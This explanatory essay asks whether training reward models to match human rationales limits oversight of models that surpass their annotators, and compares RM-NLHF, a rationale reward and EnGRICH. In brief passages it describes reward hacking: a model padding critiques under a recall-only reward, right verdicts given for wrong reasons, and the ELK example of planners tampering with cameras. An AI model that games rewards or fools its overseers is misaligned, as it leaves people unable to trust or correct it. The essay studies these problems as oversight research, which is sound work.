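# Whether imitating human rationales limits the oversight of models that outperform their overseers

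## What does it mean to oversee a model by having it match human reasons?

Rationale supervision is a method for training AI systems to judge the work of other AI systems. A person compares two answers, picks the better one and writes down why. Training then rewards the system for reaching the same verdict and for giving the same reasons. Several research groups, including Alibaba's Qwen team, published versions of the method in 2026. The method assumes that the person's reasons are worth copying, which is reasonable while the person understands the answers better than the system does. But on a growing number of tasks, AI models now match or beat many of the people who grade them, and the effect of copying the grader's reasons is much less clear in those cases.

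### From human judgments to a reward model

Most chatbots learn how to respond to users through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences, usually by asking people to compare two of the model's answers, and use them to train a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step requires far more scores than people could provide by hand, so the reward model does the scoring instead.

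An annotator is a person, either a specialist or a crowd worker, who is paid to judge model outputs. An overseer is any person or model whose judgments are used to train or check another model. Overseers therefore include annotators as well as reward models, which are trained on annotators' judgments.

The ordinary reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training fits these numbers to the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

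P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that the annotator's choice shows the model which answer won but not which qualities decided it. The model therefore relies on features that winning answers tend to share across the dataset, such as detail or a polite tone. On a maths problem, it may reward a long solution because it cannot work out whether the solution is correct.

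A generative reward model reads both answers, writes a critique that names particular strengths and faults, and then gives its verdict. A critique is one kind of rationale, the broader term for any written reasons behind a judgment. Writing the critique first lets the model work out what matters in the case at hand and gives people something to inspect. It does not automatically produce better verdicts, and Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to trail ordinary ones on standard tests. Size seems to matter, since Wang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but that generative ones gained much more from growing larger.

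### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Developers have mostly trained generative reward models by outcome supervision, which rewards only the final verdict. If the annotator preferred A and the model says A, it earns 1; otherwise it earns 0. Nobody grades the critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues put the gap in a formula:

P(critique, verdict | answers) = P(critique | answers) × P(verdict | answers, critique)

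Outcome supervision puts a check on the last factor alone. Rationale supervision puts one on both.

The missing check would matter less if correct verdicts were hard to reach by accident. When the answer to a math problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess is right one time in a thousand, so a correct answer is decent evidence of correct working. But a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a model that picks at random earns full reward half the time, whatever text it writes before its pick. A crude shortcut can do better. If the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons in some dataset, a model that always chooses the longer answer earns full reward 60% of the time, regardless of what its critique says.

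Developers who meet this problem in maths training throw out the multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank. They can't do that here, since the task is to choose between two answers. The training algorithm makes the problem worse by crediting every word of the output equally, so a bad reason that happens to precede a right verdict is reinforced along with it. Such cases are common enough to matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26% of the correct verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google model.

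Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use the term "spurious correctness" for cases where a reward model picks the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, two answers respond to someone who froze during a presentation. One offers sympathy and gentle advice in a bulleted list. The other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer but gives the bullet points as its reason.

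A reward model's reasons may matter even when its verdicts are right. Lai and colleagues took two generative reward models whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three standard tests and used each to train the same language model. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests one of the resulting models kept improving and the other collapsed. The one that collapsed had been trained with the reward model that more often gave unsound reasons for correct verdicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study compared just two reward models and its reference reasons came from another AI model working from human labels and reviews, but the result is hard to explain if only verdicts matter.

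Rationale supervision needs some way to grade reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use rationale consistency, the share of a human's separate reasons that a model's own list recovers. In one case, a user wants advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 and the idea of playing in advance. The human expert prefers answer B and gives four reasons: A leaves out the product's name, A uses hashtags, A breaks the limit, and B, though better, omits playing in advance. Two OpenAI models also choose B, so outcome supervision would score them equally. The smaller one, o3-mini, cites B's emoji and its announcement that the ads are under 100 characters, and recovers none of the four reasons. The larger one, o3, checks the length and looks for the name, and recovers three.

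This differs from the better-known process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. As Wang, Liu and colleagues note, process reward models supervise the solver, while their method supervises the judge. A judge's reasons can also be graded without a human reference. *Judging the Justification* (2026) drops reference explanations, partly because of their cost and partly because collecting them does not establish that a model's reasons support its verdict.

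Matching human reasons is usually called imitation, a term that covers several kinds of copying. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that much of machine learning already copies people. For example, object recognition systems copy human labellers, and translation systems copy translators. Rationale supervision is a looser form of copying, in which the reward model writes in its own words and another language model grades how far its points match the annotator's. Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes the general approach of maximising a rater's score for how well a behaviour reproduces the intended one. Because the model is trained on that score, what it learns depends heavily on what the score counts.

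### What "limit" and "outperform" can mean

Suppose an annotator compares two summaries of a drug trial and prefers the first. She lists four faults in the second: it gives the wrong dose, omits the side effect that made patients drop out, says the trial lasted twelve months when it lasted six, and recommends the drug to people over 75, whom the trial excluded. She misses a fifth. The summary says the drug works especially well in one subgroup of patients, but the researchers tested twenty subgroups without correcting for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty tests of a useless drug will produce one "significant" result on average by chance. A generative reward model also prefers the first summary, but it detects all five errors in the second.

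Someone who objects that imitating this annotator sets a limit could mean a limit on measurement. The score compares the model's critique with her list, which has nothing about subgroups, so past some level of skill a better critique may no longer earn a better score. This can be true of a finished model that is no longer being trained, and measuring that model badly doesn't reduce its ability.

The objection could also be that training a model to resemble the annotator makes it no better than she is. The model stops mentioning subgroup errors because mentioning them never raised its reward, or because it lowered it. This is a stronger claim, and it doesn't follow from the measurement problem. If mentioning an extra fault leaves the score unchanged, training doesn't push the model to stop mentioning it. In weak-to-strong generalization, a known effect in the other direction, a stronger model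 trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms the supervisor. Researchers measure this effect as performance gap recovered (PGR). Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model's best score, after training on correct labels, is 80%. If the strong model scores 70% after training on the weak supervisor's labels, it has recovered half the gap, and PGR is 0.5. If training strictly limited the model to its supervisor's level, PGR would be zero.

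The objection could also concern verification. The annotator reads the model's fifth point and can't tell whether it is a real error or a fluent invention. This limit comes from the overseer and would remain without imitation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a stark example in which a system predicts what cameras will show, and planners choose the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor then contains the information that something has gone wrong, but the person watching the footage sees only happy people.

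Someone who fails to find a fault may still be able to confirm it when it is pointed out. Our annotator overlooked the subgroup error, but she might well agree within five minutes if she had the trial report open and someone pointed out the twenty tests. In that case her list limits the measurement, even though her judgment is good enough for verification. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, and several of its proposals rely on people recognising more than they can find. In debate, for example, models argue opposing sides and a less capable judge decides. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed, and the results so far depend a good deal on the task.

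Whether a model outperforms humans depends on which humans it is compared with. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic on sandwiching, which tests whether ordinary participants can get reliable work out of a model that is more capable than they are at a task but less capable than experts. The researchers recruited five people for each of two tasks. On specialised exam questions, one person working without the model scored 84%, while the other four scored 57%. On questions about long stories with a five-minute time limit, one person scored 89%, against 49% for the others. Both high scorers beat the model's best result, so the model was ahead of the typical participant but behind the best one. Bowman and colleagues reasonably left these two people out of the analysis, since the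 design calls for participants who lack something the model can supply.

A model can also beat the best annotator without beating all of them combined. If ten people review the two drug-trial summaries, most may miss the subgroup error, while the one biostatistician catches it but misses the wrong dose. Only their combined list has all five faults. A model that finds all five is well ahead of the average annotator, and hiring a better annotator would narrow that gap. The model also beats the biostatistician by one fault, and merging the lists would close that gap. Human reasons run out only when the model finds something that is on nobody's list, and hiring more people of the same kind won't help then.

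### Two opposing positions

Some researchers hold that human judgment caps what a model can learn from it. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the broadest version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that rewarding a system according to what a person thinks of its actions, before anyone has seen the consequences, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover strategies that the person underrates. A system that copies human thought also copies its mistakes. If it had learned from the reasoning of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem by animism, and correcting that took experiments, which more of the same reasoning could not replace. Silver and Sutton are writing about AI agents in general, but their argument extends easily to rationale supervision. Outcome supervision doesn't constrain the critique, so the reward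 model may bring up the subgroup error as long as its verdict is right. Once the reasons must match as well, the annotator's blind spots affect the critique as well as the verdict.

Others think that by copying human reasons, a model can learn a way of checking that it can apply to new cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that under outcome supervision their model stopped checking carefully and relied on superficial cues, and that rewarding human-like reasons restored the checking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that the standards implicit in a small set of human critiques carry over to comparisons that no human critiqued. Both groups were trying to fix bad reasoning in reward models and used people as the standard, so applying their work to a model that knows more than its annotators requires a further argument. Roughly, the argument is that the annotator's four faults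 serve as worked examples. She checked the dose against the trial report, then the duration, then who took part, and a model that learns to check every claim in a summary against the report will eventually reach the sentence about the subgroup, whether or not she did.

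## How are reward models trained to match human critiques, and what do they gain?

Training a reward model to match human critiques requires many comparisons in which people have explained their choices. Three research groups published methods for this training in 2026, and all took their critiques from HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains about 40,000 comparisons between answers from 17 language models that were popular in August 2024. Most of the comparisons are based on prompts that people had sent to chatbots. For each pair of answers, three to five annotators rated how much better one was than the other and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They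 could search the internet but could not use language models. The researchers kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed most closely. If even those were far apart, they dropped the pair because they thought the question was too subjective or annotators had missed something important.

### Rewarding overlap with a human critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues named their method RM-NLHF after their paper's title. Training produces far more critiques than people could read, so the researchers first needed an automatic way to grade them. They randomly picked 49 comparisons from HelpSteer3, each with a critique from a reward model, and decided by hand whether each critique was correct. Then they checked how often various automatic graders agreed with their judgments.

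The simplest grader is a language model that reads the two answers and decides whether the critique is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the researchers in 36 of the 49 cases, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5 mini in 24, and its older GPT-4o mini in only 13. All three did much better when they compared the core of the critique with the core of the human one, with Gemini agreeing in 45 cases, GPT-5 mini in 42 and GPT-4o mini in 36. So with a human critique to refer to, a cheap model can grade critiques that it can't assess by itself. The sample is small, though, and 42 out of 49 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 73% and 93%.

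The final version of the method uses GPT-5 mini, at roughly an eighth of Gemini's price. It lists the core arguments in the human critique, meaning the reasons strong enough to settle the comparison on their own, and does the same for the model's critique. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer. Precision is the share of the model's arguments that match one of the human's. Recall is the share of the human's arguments that match one of the model's. F1 combines the two:

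F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If all four faults on the annotator's list in the drug-trial comparison are core arguments, a model might name three of them and also falsely claim that the summary misnames the drug. Its precision and recall would both be 3/4, and so would its F1. Recall alone would be simpler, but when Wang, Wang and colleagues tried it, the model learned to keep adding criticisms, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark scores.

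The reward then depends on the verdict and on whether F1 passes a threshold:

- wrong verdict: 0
- right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less: 1
- right verdict, F1 above 0.5: 1 + λ

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the critique counts. The drug-trial critique above would earn the full reward of 1 + λ, but it would earn nothing if the wrong verdict followed it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of matching and found that many correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. They put the share at 20–30% for leading models, though they also report 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. On maths problems, right answers with invalid working were rare. In the comparisons, however, critiques counted as flawed when Gemini found too little overlap with the human critique, so the figures may include sound critiques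 that made different points.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), helps explain why the extra reward can matter. The reward model judges the same comparison eight times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If all eight verdicts are right, outcome supervision gives every attempt a 1, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With the extra λ, attempts whose critiques match the human one score higher than the rest. Much of what the model learns from human critiques therefore comes from comparisons it already gets right.

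### Predicting the reward where no human critique exists

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets don't have them. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on 164,062 comparisons, of which only 36,255 had human critiques. They first rewarded the model for matching the human critique where there was one, and only for its verdict elsewhere. This model did worse than one trained by outcome supervision on all the data. They attribute this to inconsistent rewards, since critiques of the same quality earned different amounts in different parts of the data.

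A second model, MetaRM, reads the prompt, the two answers and the reward model's critique, and predicts the reward the critique would earn if compared with a human one. It learns this from HelpSteer3, where the actual reward is available. When a comparison has no human critique, a right verdict earns 1 plus any amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1, and a wrong verdict still earns 0.

MetaRM grades critiques without a list of human reasons, so it has to estimate from the answers what a person would have objected to. It is in effect a model of the annotators' standards. A fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate as the reward model's critiques change during training, so Wang, Wang and colleagues retrain it at every step. Compared with the failed mixture of rewards, this raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 53.5% to 55.5% for one small model and from 61.7% to 63.6% for another.

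In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% on the seven benchmarks when trained with RM-NLHF and 61.6% when trained with outcome supervision. Wang, Wang and colleagues report the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain is just under two points rather than 3.2. They also found that MetaRM worked better when it learned only from HelpSteer3 than when it also learned from comparisons with verdicts alone, and took this as a sign that the human critiques transfer well. With the corrected average, the difference between the two versions is 0.1 points.

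The effects were larger when they put the reward models to use. They trained the same language model once with each reward model and compared the results on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests on which other AI models judge the answers. Averaged over four judges, the language model trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%. They also had each reward model choose the best of eight candidate programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark with automatic tests. The programs RM-NLHF chose passed 86.0% of the time, while those the outcome-trained reward model chose passed 75.0% of the time, slightly less than the 77.1% the language model achieved without any selection. This is better evidence than most of the benchmark scores, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what an annotator would think of it.

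### Matching reasons one by one

Wang, Liu and colleagues compare lists of reasons, whereas RM-NLHF compares whole critiques. GPT-5 splits the annotators' feedback into separate reasons. It keeps those that point to something specific in the answers, merges duplicates, and drops general remarks such as "Response 2 is better". The reward model must give its reasons as a list, with the most important first. A third model then looks through that list for the best match for each human reason. Each reason can be matched only once, so the reward model can't earn credit for several specific reasons with a single vague complaint.

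The score for the list is its average precision, a measure from research on search engines, which rewards putting relevant results near the top. Write P@k for the share of the first k reasons that match a human reason. Then:

rationale reward = (sum of P@k over every position k that holds a match) / (number of human reasons)

final reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

In the advertising example, o3 recovered three of the expert's four reasons. If those three come first in its list, P@1, P@2 and P@3 all equal 1, and the rationale reward is 3/4. If o3 had put two irrelevant reasons first, the matches would be in positions three to five, and the reward would fall to (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. The smaller o3-mini, which recovered none, would get 0.

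This gives the annotator's list much more influence than it has in RM-NLHF, where a right verdict gets a reward of 1 by itself and a matching critique adds a bonus. Here, a right verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward, the same as a wrong verdict.

Multiplying by the outcome reward also keeps the reward dependent on the verdict, which turned out to be necessary. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the rationale reward alone, it learned to produce verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasons. They don't say how often this happened. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a related test in which MetaRM's prediction was the only reward on comparisons without human critiques. One model improved very slightly. The other dropped from 52.0% to 35.6% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers areas including factual accuracy, maths and safety. Human reasons have so far been useful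 as an addition to human verdicts, but neither group made them a reliable substitute.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3. They tested the models on RM-Bench, which measures whether a reward model detects subtle errors and ignores differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which measures whether it picks the correct answer to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

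| Benchmark | Model | Outcome supervision | With rationale reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Qwen3 14B | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench | Qwen3 30B | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench | Qwen3 14B | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench | Qwen3 30B | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on the verdicts in HelpSteer3. For comparison, the best of these, built on a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench.

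The gains vary a lot by subject. On JudgeBench's code questions, the 30-billion-parameter model went from 76% to 95%. It didn't improve on JudgeBench's maths questions, and on RM-Bench's, where it already scored 96%, it lost a fraction of a point. This is roughly what one would expect if outcome supervision had taught the model poor methods for checking code and good ones for checking maths.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a language model with each of the 30-billion-parameter reward models and tested the results on Arena Hard v2. On creative writing, the model trained with the critique-matched reward model scored 69.1%, against 62.0% for the one trained with the outcome-trained reward model. On the other hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. They attribute the larger gain on creative writing to the constraints that writing prompts often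 contain, such as word limits and required elements, which a careless judge overlooks.

The training made the reward model's reasons somewhat more like the annotators'. It raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37% on HelpSteer3, while outcome supervision lowered it to 21%. On creative-writing comparisons judged by a different group of annotators, the training raised consistency by just 1.4 points. A model trained specifically to recover human reasons therefore still misses most of them, though it improves on JudgeBench.

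### Learning to write the checklist

RM-NLHF and the rationale reward both use a human critique as an answer key for one comparison. In EnGRICH, Li and colleagues use human critiques to train a model that writes answer keys for new comparisons.

This model, the rubric generator, reads a prompt and two answers and writes up to five points that a good critique should make. For the drug-trial summaries, one point might be that the second summary gives the wrong dose. To teach it, Li and colleagues took 12,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max turn the human critiques into rubrics. A second model, the verifier, reads the reward model's critique and labels each point in the rubric as a match, missing or incorrect. If there are m matches, u missing points and e incorrect ones, the critique's score is:

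q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three matches, one omission and one error, q is 6/9, or 0.67. If the model had left out the point it got wrong, q would be 6/8, or 0.75, so an error lowers q more than an omission does. As in RM-NLHF, q counts only when the verdict is right, and the reward is then 1 + 0.5q.

Another 48,000 comparisons have verdicts but no human critiques. Here the rubric generator learns from the verdicts. The reward model writes several critiques of the same two answers, some of which end in the right verdict and some in the wrong one. A useful rubric should give the first kind higher scores. For each rubric it writes, the generator therefore earns the average, over all pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, of:

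log σ(q of the right attempt − q of the wrong attempt)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward rises as the rubric separates the two kinds more clearly. On the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, the generator must also rank attempts with the same verdict in the same order as the human-derived rubric.

EnGRICH also uses the rubrics when all eight attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict. These attempts all earn 0, so GRPO again has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then gives the reward model one of its failed critiques, along with the rubric and the verifier's labels but not the right verdict, and has it try again. If the new attempt reaches the right verdict, it replaces the old one.

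Li and colleagues tested their method on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-12B. They also ran the two earlier methods on the same models, which makes theirs the only direct comparison of the three. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench but not JudgeBench.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Reproducing the text of human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
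| Outcome supervision | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale reward | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH without second attempts | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| EnGRICH without the reward for critiques | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| EnGRICH with critique supervision on the 12,000 only | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH with the rubric generator frozen | 66.2% | 66.7% |

EnGRICH beat outcome supervision by about three points on both models. Its gains on RM-Bench were smaller, at 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Gemma. It also gave the best results when Li and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, the language model trained with EnGRICH scored 21.4%, compared with 19.2% with outcome supervision.

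The two earlier methods, however, did no better than outcome supervision. This counts less against the rationale reward, which needs a human critique for every comparison. Li and colleagues could therefore train it on only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons, and it roughly equalled outcome supervision with a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF had no such disadvantage, because MetaRM let it use all 60,000. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than their rivals', and the models here were smaller than the ones on which the rationale reward had done best. Even so, the result leaves the gains from matching human critiques unsettled. They seem to depend on the model, the data and the benchmark.

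The second row of the table shows the purest form of imitation, where the model learns to reproduce the human critiques and verdicts. It scored well below outcome supervision on both models, and for Qwen it was worse than no training. The rationale reward did much better with the same 12,000 comparisons. Rewarding a model for making the annotator's points in its own words seems to work better than teaching it to write what the annotator wrote.

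In the last row, which matters most for the question of imitation, the rubric generator learns from human critiques and then stays fixed while the reward model trains. Qwen loses almost all of its advantage over outcome supervision, and Gemma does slightly worse than it would with outcome supervision. So the standards the generator learned from human critiques were not enough by themselves. They became useful once it could revise them according to which critiques led to correct verdicts. The reward for critiques still contributes something that verdicts don't. Without it, the share of Gemma's correct verdicts that came with poorly matching critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

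Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 and found that each increase improved both the model's verdicts and its critiques. This is some evidence that the human input matters. But Qwen3.7-Max wrote the rubrics from those critiques and labelled the verifier's training examples, so more human critiques also meant more supervision from a strong AI model, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

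### What the benchmarks can show

How much we can learn about oversight from these gains depends on where the benchmarks' right answers come from. In five of the seven benchmarks that Wang, Wang and colleagues used, the right answer is the one people preferred. Three rely on majority votes, one on a single person's choice, and one on the number of upvotes a text received online. A higher score on these benchmarks means closer agreement with people, as one would hope after training a model to give people's reasons. It can't show that a model has overtaken them, because a reward model that correctly preferred an answer most voters had misjudged would lose a point.

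RM-Bench and JudgeBench have less of this problem because most of their answers can be checked. Wang, Wang and colleagues left both out because the benchmarks predate the base models, which might have seen the questions in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran the same risk with Qwen3, but earlier exposure should have helped their outcome-trained and rationale-trained models about equally, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them. The JudgeBench gains are the strongest result for rationale supervision. The annotators had commented on ordinary chats, science questions and code, and the model became better at judging difficult problems that none of them had seen. This fits the idea that the model learned ways of checking answers as well as particular objections.

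Still, improving on new problems is different from improving on problems that are too hard for the annotators. Somebody had to know the answers to build JudgeBench. More importantly, the people who wrote the training critiques mostly understood what they were judging, since they had relevant qualifications and the answers came from models that are now more than two years old. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also filtered out many of the comparisons on which annotators disagreed sharply, which probably include many that some annotators didn't understand well enough to judge. Any trouble that imitation causes when annotators are wrong or miss the main point would therefore be hard to detect with this dataset.

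It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the critiques being human. None of the three groups compared human critiques with AI critiques of similar quality, and Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human ones may prove unnecessary. Wang, Liu and colleagues expect them to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because even the best of the 19 models they tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. That argument assumes the human reasons are the right standard, but a model could also score 40% because it gave other valid reasons.

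A direct test would use a subject in which the model outperforms the annotators and someone else has established the right answers. It would train one reward model on the annotators' verdicts alone and another on their verdicts and reasons. It would then compare the two reward models on pairs of answers where the annotators chose the right answer but missed the most serious fault in the other.

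## What does a matching score do to a critique better than the annotator's?

Working through the scoring formulas by hand gives part of the answer without an experiment. In the drug-trial comparison, the reward model's critique gives the same verdict as the annotator's and lists the same four faults, plus the subgroup error, which she missed. Its critique is better than hers, but whether it scores higher depends on the formula.

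### Adding a fault that she missed

The rationale reward that Wang, Liu and colleagues use is average precision, which depends on where the matches stand in the model's list. If the subgroup error comes last, the four matches fill the first four positions and the reward is 1.00. If it comes first, the matches move down to positions two to five, and the reward is:

(1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 ≈ 0.68

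Listing the subgroup error second, third or fourth would reduce the reward to 0.80, 0.89 or 0.95, compared with 1.00 for a critique that never mentions subgroups. The model can mention the extra fault without losing reward only if it lists it below everything the annotator noticed. But the training prompt requires the model to put its most important reason first, and if that reason is the subgroup error, the model loses almost a third of its reward.

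Something similar happens in one of the cases that Wang, Liu and colleagues published. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer suggests that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself mesmerised, and the annotators' list has three objections to it. GPT-5 makes all three, but its second objection is a different one, that the answer brings in Geoffrey Howe instead of Douglas Hurd, who was one of Thatcher's ministers. GPT-5's rationale consistency is 100%, but the training formula would give it only (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.81, because its matches are in first, third and fourth place. One annotator had noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the model that turned the feedback into a list dropped the remark as extraneous. A valid point can therefore be missing from the list even when a human noticed it.

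This version of GRPO sets how strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt by dividing the attempt's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven attempts earn 1.00 and the eighth earns 0.68 because it puts the subgroup error first. The eighth gets −2.65. Because of the division, it would get the same value if it had put the subgroup error fourth and earned 0.95, or picked the wrong summary and earned 0. Real groups are rarely this uniform. The trained model still misses most human reasons, so its attempts differ in many other ways, and a gap of 0.05 would have little effect. But as a model gets better at matching, its groups become more uniform, and a misplaced extra point has more effect on training.

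RM-NLHF, the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, ignores order. If the model matches all n of the human's core arguments and adds x of its own, then:

F1 = 2n / (2n + x)

If the model matches all four of the annotator's arguments and adds one of its own, F1 is 8/9, or 0.89. The bonus for a matching critique requires an F1 above 0.5, so the model could add up to seven extra arguments in total and still get it. There is less room when the annotator's critique is shorter. If the annotator gives two core arguments and the model matches both and adds four valid ones, F1 is exactly 0.5. The model then loses the bonus, although its correct verdict still earns 1.

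A special rule can leave even less room for extra arguments. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, the grader's instructions make that error the only reference point, and two extra arguments are enough to lose the bonus. If the grader treats the wrong dose as fatal, the model's four other points all count as extras, and F1 is 2/6, or 0.33. The instructions apply this rule only to the human critique, so, taken literally, even an exact copy of the annotator's critique would lose the bonus. The three other faults it names would count as extras, giving an F1 of 0.40.

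EnGRICH, Li and colleagues' method, checks only whether the critique covers the points in a rubric. Extra points don't lower the score, wherever they appear in the critique.

All of these formulas score a true extra point and a false one the same. If the model had opened its list with an invented complaint that the summary misnames the drug, average precision would still be 0.68, F1 0.89 and the EnGRICH score 1.00. Penalising extras is useful because it discourages invention and the padding that a reward for recall alone produced. EnGRICH has no such penalty, but Li and colleagues found its critiques about as long as those of other methods, so padding doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. To penalise only the false extras, a grader would have to judge them without the annotator's help.

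Extra points can also lower a model's score in evaluation. Wang, Liu and colleagues allow each model five reasons when they measure rationale consistency. If the annotator gave four reasons, the model can list them all and still include the subgroup error. But if it finds a second fault that she missed and ranks both of its own discoveries highly, one of her reasons drops off the list and the score falls to 75%. The human lists in their main benchmark contain three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4, so some leave no room for an extra one. Some of the leading models' shortfall could come from valid reasons that crowd out human ones.

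### Omitting or contradicting one of her reasons

Now suppose the annotator is wrong about the dose because she misread the trial report. The summary's dose is correct, and her other three reasons and her verdict are sound. The model can repeat her mistake, leave out the dose or say that the dose is right. The table compares these choices with adding the subgroup error. It assumes that RM-NLHF's grader counts every point as a core argument and finds no fatal error, and that EnGRICH's rubric consists of her four reasons.

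| Critique | Rationale reward | RM-NLHF (F1) | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of her reasons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four, then the subgroup error | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The subgroup error, then all four | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Her three sound reasons only | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Her three sound reasons, then "the dose is right" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under every formula, the critique that copies the annotator's mistake gets the top score. The matching model's instructions assign 0 to both a missing reason and a contradicted one, so a contradiction lowers the rationale reward more than an omission only if it is listed above a match. If it were listed first, the reward would fall to 0.48.

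EnGRICH penalizes a critique more for contradicting a rubric point than for omitting it, which is useful when the rubric is right. If a rubric point says that a multiplication is wrong, a critique that calls it correct has made an error that a critique that doesn't mention it has not. But the verifier is told to judge only how the critique addresses the points it receives, so a critique that corrects a false point gets the same label as one that denies a true one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures quality relative to the rubric and the verifier's labels, which may contain errors.

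The effect on training is smaller than the table may suggest. In RM-NLHF, all five critiques clear the threshold and earn the same reward. The threshold discards information about quality, but it gives the model room to correct the annotator. In EnGRICH, the reward is 1 plus half the score, so it falls from 1.50 for copying the mistake to 1.43 for omitting it and 1.375 for contradicting it. EnGRICH also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference stays small. The rationale reward has neither RM-NLHF's threshold nor EnGRICH's protection against magnifying small differences.

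EnGRICH has a further protection, because its rubric generator works without access to the human critique of the comparison being judged. One annotator's misreading of a table is therefore unlikely to enter the rubric, but a misconception that many annotators share could. The subgroup error could also enter the rubric if the generator learned that critiques mentioning such errors tend to reach the right verdict.

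### When her verdict is wrong

In a harder case, the second summary's only fault is the subgroup error, and the first summary makes a less serious error by misstating the trial's duration. The annotator notices the wrong duration, misses the subgroup error and prefers the second summary. A model that detects both faults picks the first summary and earns 0 under all three methods, however good its critique, because each method gives a reward only when the model's verdict matches hers.

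Outcome supervision would also give the better critique 0, so rationale supervision adds no further penalty here. But among the attempts that agree with the annotator, outcome supervision rewards all equally, while rationale supervision gives the most reward to those that defend her mistaken verdict with her reasons.

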